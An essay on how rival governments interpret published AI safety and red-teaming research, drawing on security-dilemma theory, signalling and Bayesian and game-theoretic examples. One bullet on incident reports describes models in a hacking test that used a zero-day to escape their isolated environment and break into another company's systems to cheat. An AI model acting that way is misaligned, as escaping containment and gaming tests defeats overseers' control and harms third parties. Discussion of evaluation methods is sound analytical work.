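# How rival states read published AI safety and red-teaming research

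## What gets published, and who reads it in a rival capital?

AI companies and dedicated institutes in several governments test whether AI models could help someone break into a computer network, make a pathogen or do other serious harm. They publish many of the results. They write the reports for customers, regulators and people who defend networks, but anyone can download them, including analysts who work for rival governments. The most important rivalry here is between China and the United States, which lead the development of the most advanced models.

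A defence analyst reads such a report to judge how much of a threat the other side poses. Analysts usually divide threat into capability (what a state could do) and intent (what it means to do), since a threat needs both. Test results bear directly on capability but contain very little about intent, so the reader has to fill that in from doctrine, past conduct, or suspicion. The same results can also be evidence that the technology endangers its owners as much as their rivals.

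### What an evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model's inclination is not evidence of what the company or its government wants, though a hurried reader could take it that way. Red-teaming is a looser term for when people attack their own system, or use it as an attacker would, to find out what could go wrong. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

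A test of hacking skill, for example, might measure whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw. A buffer overflow arises when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data and never checks that the data fit. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who shapes it well can take control of the program. Evaluators put flawed programs on an isolated machine, give the model the code and some tools, and count how many of the flaws it exploits. A model with its safeguards in place might refuse, which wouldn't show whether it has the skill. Evaluators may therefore use a version that has had no safety training, or train the model further on the dangerous task. As a result, the published score may be for a model that no customer can get.

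On one such test, CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this example to argue that a test score can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that gets 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions right will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score doesn't establish how well it would do against real networks.

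A score doesn't measure harm either. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno describes money, expertise and access as what brings an actor closer to causing harm. A model adds to these, and how much that matters depends on how much the actor already had. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried such work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. An intelligence service with its own hackers and laboratories starts with far more than those volunteers did, and a foreign analyst who wants to know what a rival state could do with the model will find few published tests that measure it.

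### What comes out, and why

The publications that carry such findings differ in form, and so do the reasons for issuing them.

- A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Regulators and critics can hold the company to it. It also works as marketing, because a model that can find flaws in well-defended software is worth paying for.
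- Government institutes publish tests of other people's models, mainly to inform ministers and warn defenders. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.
- Threat reports describe misuse that somebody has observed or inferred. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, written for the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, judged that the Chinese military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. Reports like this warn defenders, and they also advertise the firms that sell the warnings.
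- Software-flaw disclosures tell users what to fix. The delicate ones concern zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them and so open to attack. Researchers who find one normally tell the software's maker privately and publish later.
- Incident reports own up to something that went wrong. On July 21, 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had used a zero-day to get out of their isolated environment and had then broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat.

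Shevlane and colleagues also describe educational demonstrations, which are engaging videos or interactive displays of a worrying behaviour, made for policymakers or the public, with the full results as a supplement. Foreign readers have reason to be cautious about these, because their makers pick the most striking behaviour available, and a reader abroad may well see the demonstration but never the supplement. The same paper warned in 2023 that published results could spur other actors to invest in weapons or cyber programmes, so the field has not overlooked its foreign audience.

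### The route to a decision-maker

Governments seldom reveal how a foreign publication reached someone with the power to act on it. In the best-documented case, which predates modern AI, a publication made its way from a Chinese website to the American Congress.

In its 2003 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon wrote that China had reportedly developed and tested a "parasitic microsatellite", a small craft that would attach itself to a larger satellite and disable it on command. The source was a Hong Kong newspaper article. In *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, Kulacki and Wright (2004) traced the story to an October 2000 web post by Hong Chaofei, a self-described military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui province who ran a bulletin board full of fanciful secret weapons. Hong's description closely resembled two observation satellites that Tsinghua University engineers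 had presented openly at an American conference in 1999, with a short paragraph added on how the craft would attach itself to its target. If Kulacki and Wright are right, the story began with published civilian science.

The story then changed a little each time it was passed on. In January 2001 the Hong Kong paper, which had recently become a tabloid, tidied Hong's prose, making it more believable. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), the US agency that monitored foreign media for the intelligence services, translated the article, and a think-tank review of Chinese space capabilities cited the translation in 2002. The Pentagon included the claim in 2003 with the caveat that it "cannot be confirmed", then repeated it in 2004, adding that China had tested the system on the ground and would soon test it in space. Trade outlets then picked up the story. According to CISSM, a research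 centre at the University of Maryland, Space.com gave a third of one article to it. By then more than 70 versions were circulating on Chinese sites. Hong had written in February 2003 that American reactions suggested China was nearly ready to deploy the system.

Along the way, the claim was separated from its author, which left readers no way to judge it. It also gained polish, an official translation and a respectable citation. The Pentagon's caveats survived, but they had little effect once the claim appeared in an annual report to Congress. Kulacki and Wright's account calls for some caution, because they belong to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, and they had to infer which article the Pentagon had used, since the Pentagon never named it. They also took no position on whether China was building anti-satellite weapons. China was building them, and in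 January 2007 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile.

Translation errors can also mislead a rival state. In March 2005, a US Air Force intelligence centre published a boxed quotation saying that China *will* closely follow foreign military uses of space while actively developing anti-satellite weapons. Kulacki and Wright (2005), in *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, found what was almost certainly the Chinese original. It said that China *should* develop such weapons and should follow the progress of "arms control", which the American translator had rendered as "military use of space". The translator had also cut the closing words, which made clear that China had not yet decided how to respond. The translation thus turned a recommendation, whose lead author was a junior instructor at a school for artillery officers, into a statement of national intent.

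AI terms can also be misread in translation. The Chinese phrase for "AI safety" also means "AI security". *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) describes a Chinese standard that requires "red-teaming" with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The list of risks those questions must cover begins with violations of "core socialist values", but an American who reads "red-teaming" in translation may picture hackers probing a model. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" in a recent Party essay can be read as the milder "intelligence burst".

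News travels faster than technical text. On September 8, 2026, the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of September 10, Guangming Online was carrying a Global Times version under the headline "Doomsday Warning", and a day later the translator David Cowhig had put it back into English. His translation, in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), has a lurid headline but retains the qualification that the researchers were not warning of an imminent threat. So a story can be distorted each time it is relayed, but it isn't always.

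Experts can help research reach a rival capital faster. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. Tsinghua University then published a full Chinese translation. Several of the paper's authors were senior Tsinghua figures, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Such experts matter because Chinese policy is not all decided at the top. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses the phrase "world of ideas", from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for the experts who inspire and frame policy.

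Official journals are the closest publications to the leadership, above all *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In May 2026 it published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and competitive landscape") by Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that monitors the leading models. Yu (2026) reported that the time between versions of the top models had shrunk from months to weeks since 2024, and that leading Chinese teams often catch up within one or two versions. Yu mentions safety, including leaks of sensitive data by a popular AI agent, but the main message for officials is about how fast AI is advancing and where China stands relative to its competitors.

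### Who does the collecting

China has monitored foreign science under statutes dating back to 1958, and this monitoring supported its nuclear weapons programme. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimate that the system employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, served by more than a dozen specialist journals. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", which may help explain why China turns to open publications first. The United States mostly uses them to support secret reporting. A system card is routine material for the Chinese workforce, and collecting one is not evidence of a plot. In CSET's *The US Could Learn Something from China's Spy Tactics*, William Hannas, who has studied the system at length, calls open-source gathering arguably the "most benign aspect" of China's pursuit of foreign technology.

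Recorded Future (2023) found that China's military buys open-source research from private firms, state enterprises and universities, including research on foreign science and technology. Staff at an information research centre in its Academy of Military Science have written about using generative AI for this work. They expect it to speed up collection and analysis, but fear that competitors will use the same tools to plant fake technical documents. Haver adds that models built to conform with Party ideology could bias the analysis. Analysts who expect planted documents also have some reason to doubt genuine safety reports.

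The American effort is smaller and more scattered. FBIS became the Open Source Center, and Cheng (2020) complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that its output was by then available only on government-approved computers. Universities and think tanks fill part of the gap. CSIS publishes translations with commentary, such as that by Arcesati and Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, and CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines Chinese military procurement requests. The work is slow. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* lists Chinese guidelines on AI standards that came out in July 2024 and appeared in CSET's English translation in October 2025. CSET wants a national centre for analysing foreign science, but it produces such analysis itself, so it is hardly a neutral judge of the need.

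### What the reader wants to know

Readers may consult the same report to learn what a rival can do, when it will have a capability, what it wants, and whether everyone is in danger. Evaluations are most useful for judging capabilities, subject to the limits above. Predicting when a rival will have a capability takes other evidence, because a system card describes a model that already exists and the laboratory may hold a stronger one. A company's test results reveal very little about intentions, and the company's intentions may differ from its government's. To judge whether everyone is in danger, readers need to know if the harm would come from one state using the model or from anyone's model getting out of control.

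A single text can describe a shared danger and also blame other countries, and a reader could come away with either message. People's Daily (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), introduces the interview with a foreign open letter that called for a temporary ban. Zeng warned against an arms race and said it was better to go a little slower and get safety right. The interviewer remarked that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor.

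Foreign readers also have to judge whether the alarm is sincere. People may voice alarm to sell a product, hobble a competitor, win a budget or influence a foreign government. Sincere alarm can serve those ends too, so a speaker who benefits is not necessarily lying. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called irresponsible racing, said that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt" and that they sounded calmer in the press than in private. Giving up the job lends him some credibility. But Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, took up Coxon's warning and argued that China too needed to be made "properly scared". A Chinese official who reads that could reasonably wonder whom the warnings are for. In London, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's alarm seriously but objected to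 its use as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China.

American readers have the same doubts about Chinese statements. Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy head of the Academy of Military Science, called for United Nations limits on AI in warfare. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* compared his appeal with Chinese military research on AI and concluded that the government's real interest was the opposite. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a state can want limits and still arm itself in case it fails to get them.

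What officials tell their own side and do at home is better evidence of sincerity. *AI Safety in China #20* records that China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, discussed AI in a 2025 essay on national security in *Qiushi*, whose main audience is Party cadres. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that the Anthropic researchers described. Such preparation is hard to explain as a performance for foreigners, though it doesn't show what else the government is preparing for.

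## Why can defensive research look like preparation for attack?

A government that searches widely used software for flaws ends up with a list of repairs to make. If a rival runs the same software, the list also shows where to attack it. An analyst for the rival who learns of the search can't tell from that alone whether the government plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, and it seems prudent to assume the latter. Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of problem since 1950 as the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond.

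### Fear without a villain

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each worries that others will attack or dominate it, and so acquires power. The others then feel less secure and "prepare for the worst", which gives the first state new cause for worry. This cycle can occur even if no state wants a war. Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view from past conflicts in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). During the fighting, each side sees only the enemy's sins, but historians writing long afterwards often find that both sides were half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that they were caught in a terrible predicament.

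Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether leaders could overcome the mutual suspicion that Butterfield called "Hobbesian fear". As *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008) recounts, Butterfield saw no prospect of this, while Herz thought that adversaries could learn to see their own behaviour from the other side and reconsider actions that had looked hostile. If Butterfield was right, a laboratory can do little to make its research look harmless abroad.

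In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, and used the British navy to illustrate the problem. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid a rival's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that Germany ran no risk comparable to Britain's, because no naval victory would bring the British any closer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

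Jervis's discussion of anti-submarine research comes closer to AI red-teaming. During the Cold War, missile submarines were stabilising because they could survive a first strike and retaliate, while posing little threat to the other side's submarines. A peaceful state could in principle show good faith by doing no research on hunting submarines, but then it wouldn't know what its rival might be able to do and couldn't be confident that its own boats were safe. So even a purely defensive state has good reason to learn how to find and sink submarines. A developer who tests whether an AI model can break into networks is in much the same position, since it is hard to prepare for an attack without learning how it works.

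### Jervis's four cases

According to Jervis, how much one state's defence frightens another depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. The second is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell defensive from offensive work. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
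|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell defensive from offensive work** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states acquire the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states may find policies that leave both secure |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently and get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no need of offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away |

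Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the case where defense has the advantage but looks like offense, and Europe before 1914 to the case where offense has the advantage and the two look alike. European leaders in 1914 believed that whoever moved first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis concludes that the powers could have lived in the doubly stable case, where defense has the advantage and can be told apart from offense, had they understood the weapons they already owned. Beliefs about which side has the advantage can therefore do damage even when they are wrong. A published AI evaluation that reports a model finds flaws easily may persuade foreign readers that attackers now have the upper hand.

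AI-driven discovery of software flaws belongs, for now, in the doubly dangerous case, although the stakes are usually lower than in 1914. The easier half of that judgement is whether attack and defence can be told apart. Attackers and defenders can run the same model over the same code and get the same list of flaws. Their conduct differs only afterwards, when defenders tell the software's maker and attackers keep quiet. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a zero-day fits that description because it loses most of its value once the maker knows about it. A stockpile of secret flaws would therefore be good evidence of offensive plans, but outsiders can see only the flaws a state reports and cannot count the ones it holds back.

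The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge. Jervis split it into two questions, and the first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. AI makes flaws cheaper for everyone to find, but a defender also has to write a repair, test it and get it installed on every machine that matters, while an attacker may need only one neglected machine. Publishing the repair can also help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

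The second question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait. Jervis pointed out that a state with vulnerable missiles has to use them before the enemy destroys them. A state can also lose a secret flaw, because anyone might find it and have it repaired. As more states search with similar models, the holder has less time to use it. None of this measures the balance between offense and defense, and a state is under less pressure to use a flaw early if it expects to find others.

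Defenders also have advantages. Software makers hold the original code and can search it for flaws before release, and a flaw they repair properly stays repaired. If they search routinely and users install repairs quickly, the technology could move into the top right case, where the work still looks ambiguous but does less harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI could both improve cybersecurity and be a potent tool for undermining it.

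Jervis's categories are also hard to apply to software. He defined an offensive advantage in terms of destroying armies and taking territory, which hackers seldom do. He argued that the security dilemma is most severe when a state fears it could not survive being caught unprepared, and that a state which can survive an attack can wait for clearer evidence. Most break-ins are survivable, so most cyber research should cause less panic than the mobilisation timetables of 1914. Nuclear forces are the important exception. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI-assisted hacking could threaten the systems leaders use to command their weapons, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy was already inside its networks.

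### Two models of what goes wrong

If a state reacts to its rival's research by building up its own forces, whether the rival should offer reassurance or stand firm depends on what drove the reaction. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) described a spiral model, in which each state's search for security makes others insecure, all of them assume the worst, and leaders form rigid images of their own and others' intentions. Threats make this situation worse. He contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which war comes because an aggressor believes that its opponents lack the strength or will to resist, and concessions make things worse.

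A state in a spiral can mistake its rival's fear for hostile intent, as a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty shows. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression and that a nation which felt threatened by it should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis objects that this reasoning treats any complaint as evidence of guilt, because Acheson assumed the Soviet Union knew the alliance was defensive. An American laboratory that considers its hacking tests plainly defensive could make the same mistake about Chinese objections to them.

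*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), however, describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model: states that seek only security can end up competing because each responds sensibly to what it can and can't know about the other. Misperception adds to a problem that would exist anyway.

The 1930s are the standard example of the opposite mistake. British leaders believed that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake and were wary of provoking an insecure Germany. They treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judged that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany content with its position, but that it helped destroy Europe because Hitler's Germany was not content.

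Which model applies depends on the rival state. Writing about the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis argued that the central question was whether conciliation and security guarantees could end the programme. If so, sanctions and threats are likely to strengthen the other side's desire for nuclear weapons by convincing it that the United States is a menace. He added that the relationship can change as attempts at agreement fail, so historians may still disagree years later about which model applied at the start.

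AI disclosures have the same problem. A government might publish test scores showing that its models find flaws quickly, so that would-be attackers expect their tools to stop working. The same scores could frighten a state that had no plans to attack and lead it to speed up its own programme. The first government would then see a rival arming itself, as it would expect an aggressor to do under the deterrence model.

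### Why dual-use work is hard to tell apart

At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still recognise clear cases of each, even without a fine line between them. Jervis mostly sided with Simon. Fortifications can't advance into enemy territory, for example, whereas the delegates largely agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

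Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why defence and attack are harder to tell apart in hacking. An attacker who wants the option of disrupting a network in a crisis has to get in and study it beforehand. A defender also has a reason to enter foreign networks, to learn what the other side's hackers are planning. A state that discovers an intruder therefore can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence for defence or preparing an attack. Testing a model on an isolated machine is much less alarming than entering somebody's network, but the test measures skills that are useful for both kinds of intrusion.

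Civilian uses add to the doubt because an outsider must first determine whether the work has a military purpose. Jervis noted that states worry more about a rival's new railway or port when it has no commercial value, because only military reasons can explain it. Advanced AI has a great deal of commercial value, which provides an innocent explanation for building it. A strong programming assistant will sell whether or not an army ever uses it, so rivals learn little about a state's plans from its decision to build one.

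Inspection may not resolve this ambiguity for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain that inspection works better for some technologies than others, depending on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating when the uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is deeply integrated, a close look exposes other military or commercial secrets, so states refuse it. AI seems to have both problems. The same model can serve a bank and an intelligence service, and an inspector who could establish how each used it would learn far more than either wanted to reveal. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are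 imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

The thesis that applies these ideas most directly to China and the United States is *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), written at Oxford. Kot objects that most work on distinguishability looks only at the technology. Kot draws on a framework by Alan Hickey of OpenAI that assesses an AI model by its inputs, capabilities, the tasks people use it for and how far its civilian and military deployments overlap. More capable models are harder to classify because they switch easily between tasks. By that framework, an evaluation that reports only capabilities leaves out who will use the model and for what, which is the information a worried foreigner needs most.

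But even complete information about the model wouldn't explain why states react so differently to similar technology in different hands. The United States worries much less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's rise. Kot's explanation is that states also judge the country around the technology, by two characteristics:

- State-business relations, meaning how far private firms are subordinate to the state. A firm that depends on state loans, or whose board the state influences, will find it harder to refuse a request from the military.
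- Civil-military integration, meaning how far the civilian and military industrial bases share technology, staff and factories. The more they share, the more likely it is that a civilian advance will reach the armed forces.

Kot tested the argument with process tracing, which follows the sequence of events in a single case to see whether the proposed cause was at work. The thesis traces how both characteristics developed in China and then how American export controls changed from the 1990s onwards. American policy had been to approve exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. That policy works only if officials can tell these two kinds of export apart. Kot finds that, as this became harder, Washington moved from restricting particular users towards restricting advanced technology for China as a whole.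 The controls of October 7, 2022 on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment greatly raised the stakes. American officials presented them as a limited measure against China's military, but several analysts saw them as an attempt to hold back China's economy.

The account is plausible, but it rests on one case, which Kot acknowledges as its greatest weakness. The causation may also be reversed, with American officials coming to fear China for other reasons and then ceasing to trust the line between its civilian and military firms. Kot considers this possibility in the conclusion, acknowledging that indistinguishability could be a spurious variable. The Taiwan comparison doesn't rule it out, because Taiwan also differs from China in being friendly to the United States and far weaker.

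Kot's two characteristics can also be applied to the United States. Kot's thesis cites research finding that public and private defence innovation are more deeply intertwined in America than in China, and that since the late 1990s China has seen the American system as both a major threat and a model to copy. Kot also notes that American AI companies which once refused defence work have increasingly embraced it. A Chinese analyst who applied Kot's framework to an American laboratory would have some grounds for treating its safety research as potentially useful to the Pentagon, whatever the researchers intended.

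### Why "this is for defence" persuades nobody

The laboratory or its government can say that the work is defensive. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and a state with hostile plans would say the same. Cheap talk can convey real information when speaker and listener want nearly the same outcome, as when two drivers tell each other which way they will swerve, but a rival that suspects hostile intent is unsure whether the two sides do want the same outcome.

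A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways of sending one. A government can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, for example to move troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will hurt it later if it doesn't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though at a greater risk of war. Fearon was concerned mainly with states trying to show that they would fight, but the same logic applies to reassurance, where a peaceful state wants to show that it won't attack.

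An act can show that a state is peaceful only if a peaceful state would do it to be trusted and a hostile state would not. Spending a lot of money may not be enough, because a hostile state can exploit a rival who relaxes and so may value trust even more than a peaceful state does. The act therefore has to hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one. Revealing a secret flaw does this, because a hostile state loses the chance to use it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States. He accompanied this with an offer to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, which a government planning to use them would have been reluctant to make.

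How much should a published safety report change a rival's mind? A worked example with invented numbers shows how a careful reader might reason. Imagine 1,000 states that look alike to an analyst, of which 300 are hostile and 700 benign, so that the analyst begins by putting 30% on hostile intent. Then three clues arrive:

1. The state publishes its safety tests. Half of the hostile states would do so, and 60% of the benign ones.
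2. It shares the defensive benefits, such as early access to repairs, with its friends and excludes the rival. Of the hostile states, 90% would do that. So would 50% of the benign ones, perhaps out of caution or because of export rules.
3. The laboratory has close ties to the military. These are twice as likely in a hostile state, say 80% against 40%.

| What the analyst knows | Hostile states that fit | Benign states that fit | Belief in hostile intent |
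|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The state published its tests | 150 | 420 | about 26% |
| It also excluded the rival | 135 | 210 | about 39% |
| The laboratory also has military ties | 108 | 84 | about 56% |

Under Bayes' theorem, each clue multiplies the odds that a state is hostile by the chance of seeing that clue from a hostile state divided by the chance of seeing it from a benign one. Publication has a multiplier of 50/60, or about 0.83, which is so close to 1 that it hardly changes the analyst's estimate. A statement that all states would make equally often has a multiplier of exactly 1 and shouldn't change the estimate at all. Exclusion has a multiplier of 1.8 and military ties have a multiplier of 2. Together with publication, they triple the odds.

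Publishing still helps in this example. If the state had kept its tests secret and otherwise behaved the same way, the analyst's estimate would have ended at about 66%. But the state's other conduct can matter more than the report. If a government shuts the rival out, readers abroad may become more alarmed even when the laboratory words its report carefully.

The calculation assumes that among hostile states, and likewise among benign ones, the presence of one clue doesn't make another more likely. But a laboratory with military customers may exclude the rival because those customers insist on it. Counting related clues separately can make the analyst too suspicious. If the military ties fully explained the exclusion, the analyst should count the two as one clue, which would lower the estimate to about 42%.

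The analyst's initial estimate also matters. An analyst who began at 10% would finish at 25% after the same three clues, and one who began at 60% would finish at about 82%. Officials seldom update this neatly, but the example shows how two careful people can read the same report, agree on how strong each clue is and still recommend opposite policies.

### Can anyone know what another state intends?

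Some scholars would reject the exercise because they think no state can know another's intentions well enough to rely on them. Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, conclude that the safest course is to gain as much power as possible. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026), a structural realist account, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Rosato also thinks this explains their behaviour better than Jervis's balance of offence and defence. If that is right, it makes little difference which of the four cases AI belongs in, and better disclosure will do little to slow the competition.

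This objection is strongest when applied to future intentions. Jervis himself stressed that leaders can't bind their successors, so even perfect knowledge of what a government wants today would not show what it will want in ten years. But a government deciding whether to strike first, or how much to spend on its own programme, still has reason to care whether the risk of hostile intent is 26% or 56%. Kot replies to the offensive realists that a state which seizes every advantage can drive others to combine against it, and that ignoring credible signs of cooperation could be irrational.

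Competition also comes in degrees. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The agreement did not end the rivalry, and the two countries were at war by 1941. But for some years each had less to fear from the other, which may be the most that better evidence about intentions can achieve.

Another objection is that some states really are aggressive, and that a theory built around misunderstanding encourages people to explain the evidence away. Britain's experience with Hitler makes this a serious objection. But alarm is consistent with the theory. In the worked example, the analyst ends up thinking hostility more likely than not, which is the correct conclusion given those numbers. Jervis accepted that a state can reasonably draw conclusions when another acquires more than defence requires. When Mussolini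 said in January 1939 that Germany was arming for defence, Neville Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

States underestimate how threatening they look, so a rival's precautions seem excessive to them. Chamberlain could compare Germany's forces with those of the countries that might attack it, but there is no agreed measure of how much hacking research is enough for defense. Programmers keep writing new code, and a defender who stops looking for flaws soon falls behind.

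## What can a rival infer from a safety warning, and how might it respond?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Anyone who believed the warning also learned that Anthropic had built a model good enough to find the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with this episode and asks what a competitor should conclude from a warning whose technical claims are all true.

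### The laboratory and its competitor

Ding's model has two laboratories, A and B. A has tested a model and may or may not have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has passed a milestone but B could still catch up. B knows neither fact. If A has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it doesn't, it can't fake a warning, because readers can check the proof. After a warning, defenders patch the software or tighten access. B then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings its next research push forward, and Ding calls the second option pursuit.

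The warning proves that the hazard is real but contains nothing about A's progress. B can still treat it as a clue to that progress, because advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often. The table gives Ding's symbols and the invented values from the paper's example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a project yields evidence of a hazard | 20% |
| q | Chance that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced | 70% |
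| v_H, v_L | B's gain from speeding up if A is advanced (H) or not (L) | 10, 0 |
| c | B's cost of speeding up, hazard or no hazard | 3 |
| h | B's extra cost of speeding up when the hazard is real | 3 |
| b | A's return from warning: a lower risk of accident, plus any outside reward | varies |
| k | A's cost of preparing the warning | 0 to 12 |
| K_H, K_L | A's loss from pursuit if A is advanced (H) or not (L) | 3, 1 |
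| x | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | worked out below |

The warning gives B a reason to slow down and a reason to hurry. An accident would hurt both laboratories, so proof of the hazard makes rushing more costly, by h. But if A is advanced, B has more to gain by catching up. Let m be B's belief, after the warning, that A is advanced. Speeding up pays if m × v_H + (1 − m) × v_L is at least c + h. Solving for m gives the threshold:

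u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

In the example, u is (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 60%. B speeds up only if it is at least 60% sure that A is advanced.

Ding proves that when laboratories issue warnings, some pursuit follows if and only if q is greater than u. In the example, q is 70%, so B would speed up if an inspector published a positive test at random. But laboratories choose whether to publish, and that choice changes what B should believe.

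### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

An advanced laboratory loses more from pursuit because it has a valuable lead. A warns only if its return b covers the preparation cost k plus the expected loss from pursuit. This expected loss is the probability of pursuit, x, times the loss if pursuit occurs, which is K_H for an advanced laboratory and K_L for a less advanced one.

On Ding's figures, 200 of every 1,000 projects find a hazard, and 140 of those 200 are advanced. With the return b set at 4, a third of each group would warn if B never sped up. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of the warnings, and B would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, only about 12 of the 140 advanced laboratories would warn, compared with 15 of the other 60. Fewer than half of the warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B would no longer gain by speeding up.

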